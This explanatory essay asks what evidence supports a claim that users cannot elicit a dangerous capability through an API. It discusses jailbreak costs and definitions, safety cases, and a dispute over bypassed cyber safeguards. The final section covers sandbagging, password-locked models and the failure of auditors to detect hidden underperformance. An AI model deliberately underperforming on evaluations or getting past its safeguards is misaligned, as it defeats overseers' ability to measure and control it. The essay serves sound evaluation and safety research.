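# What evidence would justify claiming that a dangerous capability cannot be elicited through an API

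## The claim and where it is made

When an AI developer claims that a dangerous capability cannot be elicited through an API, it means that people who use its model over the internet will not be able to get a particular kind of harmful help from it, such as guidance on making a biological weapon or working tools for attacking well-defended computer systems. The claim matters when a company wants to sell access to a model that could give such help without safeguards. Selling access gives many people a useful product, and if the claim is true, the few who would misuse it gain little. Otherwise, anyone with an account can get expert help in causing serious harm.

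OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, stated that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then still in development. Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches it by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only the goal. Further testing settled the question when the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026) dated September 3.

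OpenAI argued that Astra's protections reduced the risk enough, not that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Those protections are training that makes the model refuse, separate programs that check for misuse, later review of traffic, and limits on who gets the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI reported that in its own tests of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company depends on its other protections for the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

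### What an API gives the developer

An API (application programming interface) lets a user's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The developer's own apps, such as ChatGPT, also count as API access here, because in both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls and the user sees only the inputs and outputs.

Every request to an API and every answer passes through the developer's machines. The developer can check a request before the model answers it, and check the answer while the model is producing it. It can keep records and review them later with slower but better tools. It can also end a conversation, close an account, or fix a weakness once for all users. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could often adjust its filters against a new method of attack within one to ten days.

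The developer loses all of this control once the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, are released. Anyone who has them can run the model on other hardware, without filters, logs or an account that the developer could close. Some developers publish their weights, and others may have them stolen. The effect on misuse is much the same, because whoever controls the weights can easily disable the protections, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025).

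An assurance about an API therefore depends on an assurance about security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 controls against the theft of model weights. One, described as preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. Model weights are so large that copying them over a slow enough outgoing connection would take long enough for someone to notice.

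### Capabilities and the measures that keep users from them

A capability is something a model can do under favorable conditions, whether or not it does so for an ordinary user. Developers define dangerous capabilities by their effects. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy them.

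Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability, by wording requests well, giving it tools, trying many times or training it further. A poor test result may come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and the two can look alike. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore commits the company to testing a form of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. It still describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what might emerge in real use, because elicitation methods keep improving after the test.

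A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from obtaining or using a dangerous capability of a deployed model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. Monitoring checks for signs of misuse across a user's activity, often after the fact, and can lead to an account ban or, in severe cases, a police report. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cautioned in 2025 that current refusal training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability unchanged. Its members usually combine several safeguards.

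A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behavior and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections against universal jailbreaks and said they were not meant to stop other jailbreaks. It reasoned that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, and so would need a method that kept working. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this, because a novice might instead get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without the model. To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers use red teams, which are people or programs assigned to defeat the safeguards.

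The harm at issue is always uplift, which is how much more likely or cheaper a harmful project becomes with the model than with the other means available. Its size depends on which other means one counts. In its 2025 report Anthropic compared the model with the tools an attacker would have had in 2023. Stein-Perlman compares it with everything else an attacker can get hold of, including published weights, stolen models and rival products with weak safeguards. If a worse-guarded model already offered the same dangerous help, a company that failed to block some of it would add almost nothing to the danger on Stein-Perlman's comparison, but that help would count in full on Anthropic's.

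### Two arguments for release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Safety cases are established in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough.

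A safety case has four parts: objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the same illustration, anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API, an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff, and the developer must write a new case once improvements in prompting or further training exceed an agreed margin. The arguments connect claims about the system to the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside red teams, supports those claims.

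The developer bears the burden of proof, because a reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. A list of completed tests does not meet that burden. Nor does showing that the developer followed its own safety policy, unless the developer also explains why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. A reviewer, ideally independent, checks the safety case before it goes to a board of directors or a regulator for a decision.

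Critics complain that safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this complaint and concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. Safety cases have still gained ground in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas, as Feakins observed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

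The central argument about a dangerous capability usually takes one of two forms. An inability argument is that the model lacks the capability, so even at its most helpful it would not help enough to cause serious harm. A safeguard argument is that the model has or may have the capability, but safeguards keep users from accessing it.

A developer who can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs fewer premises than one who relies on safeguards. A jailbreak cannot elicit a capability the model lacks, and someone who stole the weights would at least have to train the model further. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a safeguard argument for a capable but restricted system, in which the developer must also show that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities and that nobody will steal its weights.

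People sometimes draw the line between inability arguments and safeguard arguments in different places. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example of an incapable system that rests partly on refusal training. But a model that declines to answer may still be able to, so evidence about refusals belongs in a safeguard argument. The opposite confusion is possible with filtering dangerous material out of training data, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists among current safeguard practices. If filtering works, the model never acquires the capability, so the developer has an inability argument.

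### How safeguards came to carry the argument

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that relied on current models' inability, and they reserved safeguards for future systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. Such systems may have arrived within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, without having established that it needed them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the model was close enough that the company could not rule the risk out.

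OpenAI made similar announcements for ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind did so in August for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as did xAI for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the extra safeguards of 2025 to pre-release tests that could not exclude meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Failing to exclude such help is a weaker finding than showing that a model gives it, but it is enough to defeat an inability argument. A developer who still wants to release the model must then make the safeguard argument, whether or not the danger is real.

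Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, thought that the change was overdue and that the companies' earlier test reports had never supported their claims that their models were incapable. He pointed out that leading models already outscored almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. On August 27, 2025, he published a survey of the four companies' arguments for their new position. All four said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons, and that they had responded with safeguards on the API and security for the weights.

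The companies' published support for this claim varied widely. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of a plan built around classifiers, and "decent evidence" that the safeguards were fairly robust, "but not a full valid safety case". Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, not even that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs. xAI mentioned filters without describing them or saying how well they worked. It also reported that Grok 4, even without the filters, answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1 percent of them under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted xAI's assurances because the model did not refuse direct requests about a chemical weapon, though he allowed that the company might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

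The verdict is one observer's reading of public documents, and companies hold evidence that they do not publish. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, for example, is a redacted version of an internal document. But a regulator or outside customer has to judge by what is public, and on that basis the best-documented claims of 2025 fell short of the standard Buhl and colleagues set out in 2024. The survey is now a historical record, and dependence on safeguards grew in 2026. In June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to general use. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass certain biology, chemistry and cyber requests to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

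Companies word the assurance in different ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed three claims that the company might make about malicious users. The robustness claim is that they cannot cause the harm because "they cannot elicit the necessary capability". The usage monitoring claim is that OpenAI stops or catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The trust-based access claim is that the people who get access are not the kind who would cause it. Only the robustness claim concerns what a user can get out of the model. The other two could hold even if the model would help someone who asked. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

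Anthropic made a more guarded claim in 2025. It wrote that its defenses "substantially increase the time and skill required" to get harmful information, and it expected people to find new weaknesses. "Cannot" may therefore mean anything from the model lacking the capability to the capability adding nothing to what attackers already have. Without such qualifications, the claim is that users cannot elicit capability C through this API.

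## What "cannot be elicited" means and what would refute it

The claim "users cannot elicit capability C through this API" is too vague to test. The developer first has to specify the capability, the threat actor, the form of access, the budget of time and money, and the period the claim covers.

The claim must name a capability more specific than "hacking". After the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 came into dispute in June 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should block. The list includes ransomware, other malware, and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, or vulnerabilities. The classifiers should allow the repair of vulnerabilities that a user already knows about. They should block only some searches for new vulnerabilities, because Anthropic treats a search as high-risk only where other widely available models could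 not easily find the same flaw. A user who gets Fable 5 to point out a simple vulnerability has refuted the claim that the model will not find vulnerabilities, but Anthropic does not make that claim.

The threat actor is the kind of attacker a claim covers, described by skill, money, time and numbers. Skill alone can change a result by a factor of ten. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization FAR.AI, tested leading models against combinations of widely accessible jailbreak techniques. Of 1,000 combinations a program picked at random, 63 worked as universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations put together by experts, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

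The budget matters as much. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by either method, so they could state only a minimum cost for those models.

The claim has to include the form of access because a developer may offer one model in several ways. Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a claim about Fable 5's users doesn't cover those partners. The claim also has to include the period it covers because safeguards change. FAR.AI's results describe the models as they were in the week of July 13, 2026, and Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's classifiers.

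With all five fixed, a developer could make a claim that a tester could try to refute. For example, the developer might claim that for six months after release, nobody with a basic scientific education, an ordinary account, $10,000 and three months to spare will get usable instructions for making a biological weapon.

### Five strengths of the claim

The word "cannot" still has five possible meanings, and each one fails on different evidence.

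| Strength | What the developer asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model lacks the capability, even without safeguards and in skilled hands | Anyone, including the developer's own staff, gets the model to show it |
| Impossible to reach | Whatever the model can do, nobody can get this out of it through the stated form of access | One success through that access, by anyone, at any cost |
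| Too costly to reach | Nobody of the stated kind can get it within the stated budget | One success by such a person within the budget |
| Reached rarely enough | Successes over the period stay below a stated limit | A count above the limit |
| No added help if reached | A person who gets it can do no more than with the other means available | One fair comparison in which people with the model do better |

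If a capability is absent, it is impossible to reach, and a capability that is impossible to reach is too costly for any budget. The step from "too costly" to "rarely enough" is less secure. It holds if the cost claim covers everyone who might try and rules out every success within the budget. Developers and testers usually estimate average costs instead, and some attackers may succeed for less than the average. If each attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding before the money runs out and 1,000 of them try, about ten will succeed. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, a capability that users rarely reach may be cheap to reach for the few who know how.

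The claim of no added help is separate from the other four. It may be true of a model that answers every question, if public sources are just as good. A perfect filter does not establish it, because the answers it blocks may contain help that public sources don't provide.

Testers who train a model on dangerous material may demonstrate a capability they taught it rather than one it already had, so a claim of absence should state how much training a tester may add. An expensive success by a government laboratory does not refute the cost claim for amateurs as long as the laboratory keeps its method secret. Once somebody publishes a working method, others can use it at almost no cost, and the cost claim is false until the developer blocks the method. A single success seldom refutes the rarity claim. Refuting it requires a count of successes, and the developer can count only those it detects.

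Testers also have to establish which model wrote an answer, because a weaker model handles the requests that Fable 5 blocks. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher announced another jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

### Four hard cases

A user may ask many questions that each look harmless and then combine the answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If the developer defined the capability as giving a forbidden answer, the claim still holds, because the model gave none. If the developer defined it by what the user can do at the end, the combined answers refute the claim that the capability is impossible to reach, and also the cost claim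 if the user stayed within the budget. The second definition is better because the harm comes from the finished project. Under that definition, a developer could truthfully report that nobody had jailbroken the model and still be wrong that users cannot elicit the capability.

If a virologist supplies most of the knowledge and gets a complete and correct plan out of a model, that does not refute a claim about novices, who might not have known what to ask or which answers to discard. It also does not show that the model helped, because the virologist might have done as well without it. The fair comparison is with the same expert using other tools. But if the claim covers state weapons programs, which have their own experts, a moderate saving of time could be serious. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a lower score if the user needs expertise to separate good outputs from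 bad ones, but a jailbreak can get the top score for capability gain if it greatly speeds up experts' work with severe consequences.

Sometimes weaker public models give the same answer as the stronger model. If that answer falls within the capability as the developer defined it, the "impossible to reach" claim is false, but the "no added help" claim gains some support for that answer only. The stronger model might still give the answer more reliably, or complete a next step that the weaker models cannot.

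A user who gets a dangerous answer an hour before the developer closes the account has still elicited the capability. Whether the ban prevented harm depends on the project. Someone who needed dozens of answers over several weeks has lost most of the help, but someone who wanted a single working program already has it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer that relies on such measures should avoid the word "elicit" and claim instead that it stops misuse before serious harm, as OpenAI's usage monitoring claim did in 2025.

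### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Developers often support the cost claim by reporting that testers found no universal jailbreak. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how "universal jailbreak" was defined.

Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, calculate what would follow if a jailbreak became public. They assume that once the safeguards stop working, the assistant behaves as it did before the developer added them. Under that assumption, a universal jailbreak gives a user answers as good as those from unrestricted access. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks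 "a wide range of harmful behaviors", but sets no numerical threshold.

A method might get answers to 80 percent of harmful cyber requests, but vaguer answers than the unrestricted model would give. It would be universal by FAR.AI's standard but not by the one drawn from Clymer and colleagues. A different method might get full answers to 60 percent of the requests, spread over many kinds of attack. FAR.AI's standard would not count that method as universal, but Anthropic's might.

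A report that testers found no qualifying jailbreak therefore leaves different dangers open, depending on the definition. If only a jailbreak equal to unrestricted access counts, attackers may still have methods that work on almost every request with some loss of quality. Under FAR.AI's bar, they may have methods that work on up to three quarters of the requests in every domain. Under Anthropic's wording, an outsider cannot tell how much remains open without knowing what counts as "wide". Others can check FAR.AI's number, which is an advantage, but the share of requests a method unblocks is a rough guide to danger because the quarter that stays blocked might include a step the attacker needs or none of the steps that matter.

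The kind of search also matters. Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks and excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses. They wrote that their failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "does not guarantee security".

Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because they limit what an attacker can do. Its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, allowing only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this precaution a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers but reaches only material in that margin is considered minor, a milder category than narrow harmful jailbreaks.

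Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than in any earlier launch, so the classifiers at first blocked almost all biology questions, including those from legitimate users. An update on August 7, 2026, cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's testing, and Anthropic said the new classifier was better at distinguishing harmless questions from risky ones.

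The margin makes a successful bypass less alarming but also makes the claim harder to refute. After any bypass, a developer can say that the behavior lay in the margin. Outsiders can check this only if the developer published beforehand where the margin ends and the harmful behavior begins. Anthropic published its detailed list of cyber uses after its largest dispute on this point.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

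Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the model's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. That evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

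Anthropic never claimed that a bypass was impossible. In its June 12 statement, it wrote that probably no company could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that it had aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive. It called Amazon's finding narrow and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of pre-release testing. It also said that the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. In the terms used above, Anthropic was claiming that universal jailbreaks were too costly and that the narrow one gave no added help.

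The company later backed this with tests. On June 30 it reported that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

Several security experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security published *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, had read Amazon's report and argued that it showed ordinary defensive work and that blocking such work would make the model worse at repairing software. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had also reviewed the research and saw "some valid findings but no unique capabilities". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed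 a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), though Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report.

The government had reasons for caution regardless of how valuable those particular outputs were. As Uren (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, everything depends on the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give any user all of Mythos 5's abilities. Even a bypass that produces something trivial is evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued on June 13 that Amazon had got past the safeguards that keep Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities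 from ordinary customers. He said he could not see how a bypass that enabled the operation of a cyberweapon could be anything but serious.

Officials were also considering a more capable threat actor than the amateur assumed in many safety claims. In the letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Such users have experts who could make much use of a partial result. Anthropic has acknowledged that attackers can sometimes build an exploit once they know where a vulnerability lies.

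One official said the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the danger was real, a few weeks without Fable 5 would do less harm than a wave of attacks on unprepared systems. But the delay also hurt security, because defenders lost access to both models.

Officials said other models did not need the same controls because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That is compatible with Anthropic's tests, since Mythos may be uniquely dangerous even if Amazon's technique reached none of its unique capabilities. It is still unclear how much of Mythos the technique could have reached. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround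 gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Nobody has published evidence for that, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic's published comparisons do not fully answer the question either. The company checked whether weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, but those results may understate what the technique can produce. In *The Once and Future Fable 3*, Mowshowitz (2026) proposed a better experiment, using real software with an unrepaired vulnerability that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who do not know where the flaw is would look for it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, that would show that the bypass gives added help. Mowshowitz expected no difference and thought that nothing had gone wrong.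 He described the case for caution as a worry about the bypass itself, even if it did little harm.

Anthropic's account also changed. Its June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, while its June 30 post also mentioned code for exploiting one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had said that they centered on such demonstrations, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic still called the episode minor and the work routine, but its later list of high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block includes exploit development. The company therefore can't easily defend its judgment by saying that the classifiers held. The judgment depends on the finding that much weaker models could write the same code.

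Much of the public record comes from Anthropic. Amazon would not discuss the details, and Moussouris read the report because Anthropic gave it to her. The tests of weaker models are Anthropic's, as is the statement that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI.

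The decision may also have had causes unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan describe months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration, and cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. So neither the suspension nor the model's return is good evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

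To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that also stopped more harmless requests. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported Lutnick's statement that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block others.

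The claim then changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, said that users could now search for software vulnerabilities, though still not develop exploits. Some of what the classifiers had blocked in June was therefore now allowed. Anthropic had previously said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, but now said only that it had no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". That statement would still be true if testers had found a universal jailbreak just short of critical severity, so the two assurances are not equivalent.

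### Grading jailbreaks against a moving baseline

"Critical" is the top level of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners after the suspension because companies and governments had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. The levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

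An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

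The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe new vulnerability in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Getting a model to do the same thing today yields no capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

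Amazon's finding would probably rate level 0 if Anthropic's tests captured everything the technique could do. It would rate higher if the technique could also have found vulnerabilities that no other model finds. With the scale, the two sides would have had a common vocabulary in June, but they would still have needed the experiment that Mowshowitz proposed.

A moving baseline also gives developers an excuse. If two companies' models offer the same dangerous help, each company can say that its own failure adds nothing because the other's model already provides it. Each is right as long as the other leaves its model unfixed, and attackers keep the help. The least protected product could then set the standard for every developer. For example, if whatever a $58 jailbreak gets out of Grok 4.5 counts as available elsewhere, Grok's rivals can discount any failure of their own that gives attackers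 no more than that.

A company whose model is ahead of the rest cannot use this excuse. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so it cannot point to a competitor for the model's most advanced abilities. For the other abilities, the excuse depends on what counts as available. Anthropic argued in June that other models found the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. Help that anyone can get from a rival model by asking is available, but help that requires jailbreaking the rival may disappear when its developer repairs the safeguards. If the baseline excludes help obtained by jailbreaking, developers can no longer use each other's safeguard failures to excuse their own.

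They could still raise the baseline by releasing new models. Of the eight models Anthropic named as able to write the exploit demonstration, five were its own earlier products. If each new model adds only a little to what the previous one allowed, no single release has a large gain, though the total over several years may be very large. A baseline with a fixed date would reveal the total gain, as Anthropic's 2025 comparison with 2023 tools did.

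The current baseline is the right one for deciding how urgently to fix a new jailbreak, since blocking the jailbreak cannot take away help that attackers can get elsewhere. For a release decision, the developer should also report the gain over the help that was available on a fixed date. Otherwise, a low severity score may mean only that the industry has already made the same help easy to get.

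## Showing that the model lacks the capability

In an inability argument, the developer gives the model tasks that resemble parts of a harmful project and, when the model scores poorly, concludes that it could not help much with the project itself. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to such arguments, asks the developer to show that the model would be too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. Showing this would also establish that the model is too weak to be dangerous through an API.

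The conclusion follows from a low score only if five premises hold:

- The test tasks stand in for the real harm.
- The testers drew out the model's best performance.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- Users will not get more out of the model than the testers did.
- The score lies below the level at which the model would make a difference.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. In its example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The paper advises testing the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a string of text hidden in a practice system. The danger threshold is the score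 at which the non-expert, helped by the model, performs like a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. To find that score, the developer needs results from non-experts and apprentices who tried the same exercises with only an internet search.

A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick exercises the model does badly on. Separate exercises may also miss what the model can do by combining skills. The list of scenarios may leave out attacks that nobody has thought of, or that governments keep secret. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, so even an inability argument depends partly on the control that an API gives the developer.

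### Reaching for the upper limit

A model that completes a task has the capability, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because another method might have worked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the vulnerabilities of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

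Testers combine several methods, starting with tests of a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. Without one, a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted each refusal on a virology design task as a zero, so its scores show only the minimum the models can do.

Tools and long agent runs let the model execute code, look things up, find its mistakes and try another approach. The jump from 5 to 71 percent came from this kind of support.

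Attackers can try more than once, so their chance of success can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would then have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may fail every time. The attacker also has to recognize the success, which is easy with a working exploit but much harder with a laboratory plan, where testing each wrong answer could take weeks.

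Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on solved examples of the task, can bring out skills that prompting misses, but the results depend on the quality of the examples. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may have better ones, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody has examples of attacks that humans have not yet discovered.

Expert prompting can reveal capabilities that tests with ordinary users miss. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

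API users are at a disadvantage to these testers because they normally face refusals and cannot retrain the model as they like. But there are many more users than testers, and they can keep trying as long as the model is on sale, with tools that did not exist when the testers finished. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer worried about misuse needs to find only what people can elicit, not everything the model could ever do. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. If someone steals the weights, the testers lose most of their advantage.

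It is hard to measure how much capability testers missed, but a developer can estimate it by checking whether more effort still raises the model's scores. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers keep improving their methods until further work brings little gain and the model no longer fails for incidental reasons. Even then, scores may have stopped rising only because the testers ran out of ideas. The developer can also check how much later methods raised the scores of its older models, and require the current model to score at least that far below the danger threshold. If new methods have typically doubled a model's success rate within a year, a score of 30 percent gives no assurance that the model will stay below a threshold of 50 percent.

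### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

A more direct check is to hide a known capability in a model and see whether testers can recover it. This is also relevant to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. Training could also cause it by accident. For example, a model trained not to refuse openly might give poor answers where it used to decline.

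Researchers usually test elicitation methods on a password-locked model, which is trained to do badly unless the request contains a certain password. They can measure the model's true level by including the password, so they know exactly how much performance the lock hides. If a model scores 20 percent when locked and 70 percent with the password, and testers without the password raise its score to 60 percent, they have recovered four fifths of the gap.

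In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless given a password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, recovered most of the hidden capability. But *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover some deliberately hidden capabilities, while training on correct examples recovered them quickly.

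*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could tell when a model was hiding some of its ability. One team prepared five models, two of which were doing so, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

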